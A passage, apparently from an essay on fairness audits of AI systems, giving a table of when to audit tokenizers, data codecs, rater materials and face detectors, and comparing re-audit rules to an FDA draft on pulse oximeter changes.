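| Tokenizer | Before the main training run | The model's input and output layers, and the models adapted from it |
| Codec for stored training data | Before compressing the originals | Detail missing from the stored copies |
| Transcripts and pictures shown to raters | Before collecting ratings | Behaviour learned from those ratings |
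| Camera settings and face detectors | Before release and after relevant updates | Usually little, if the maker can update the software |

An auditor can test a tokenizer before the full training run by counting tokens in parallel text, which takes minutes, and then comparing small trial models. An audit after that run can still lead to fairer prices or length limits, but the developer will probably have to wait until the next model to improve the vocabulary.

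Developers also need a rule for when to repeat an audit, and the FDA's draft offers a sensible one. Under the draft, a manufacturer might not need a new clinical study if a change doesn't affect the oximeter's optical parts, signal processing or oxygen formula. By the same reasoning, a new menu in a voice assistant wouldn't require another audit, but a new codec or noise filter would.
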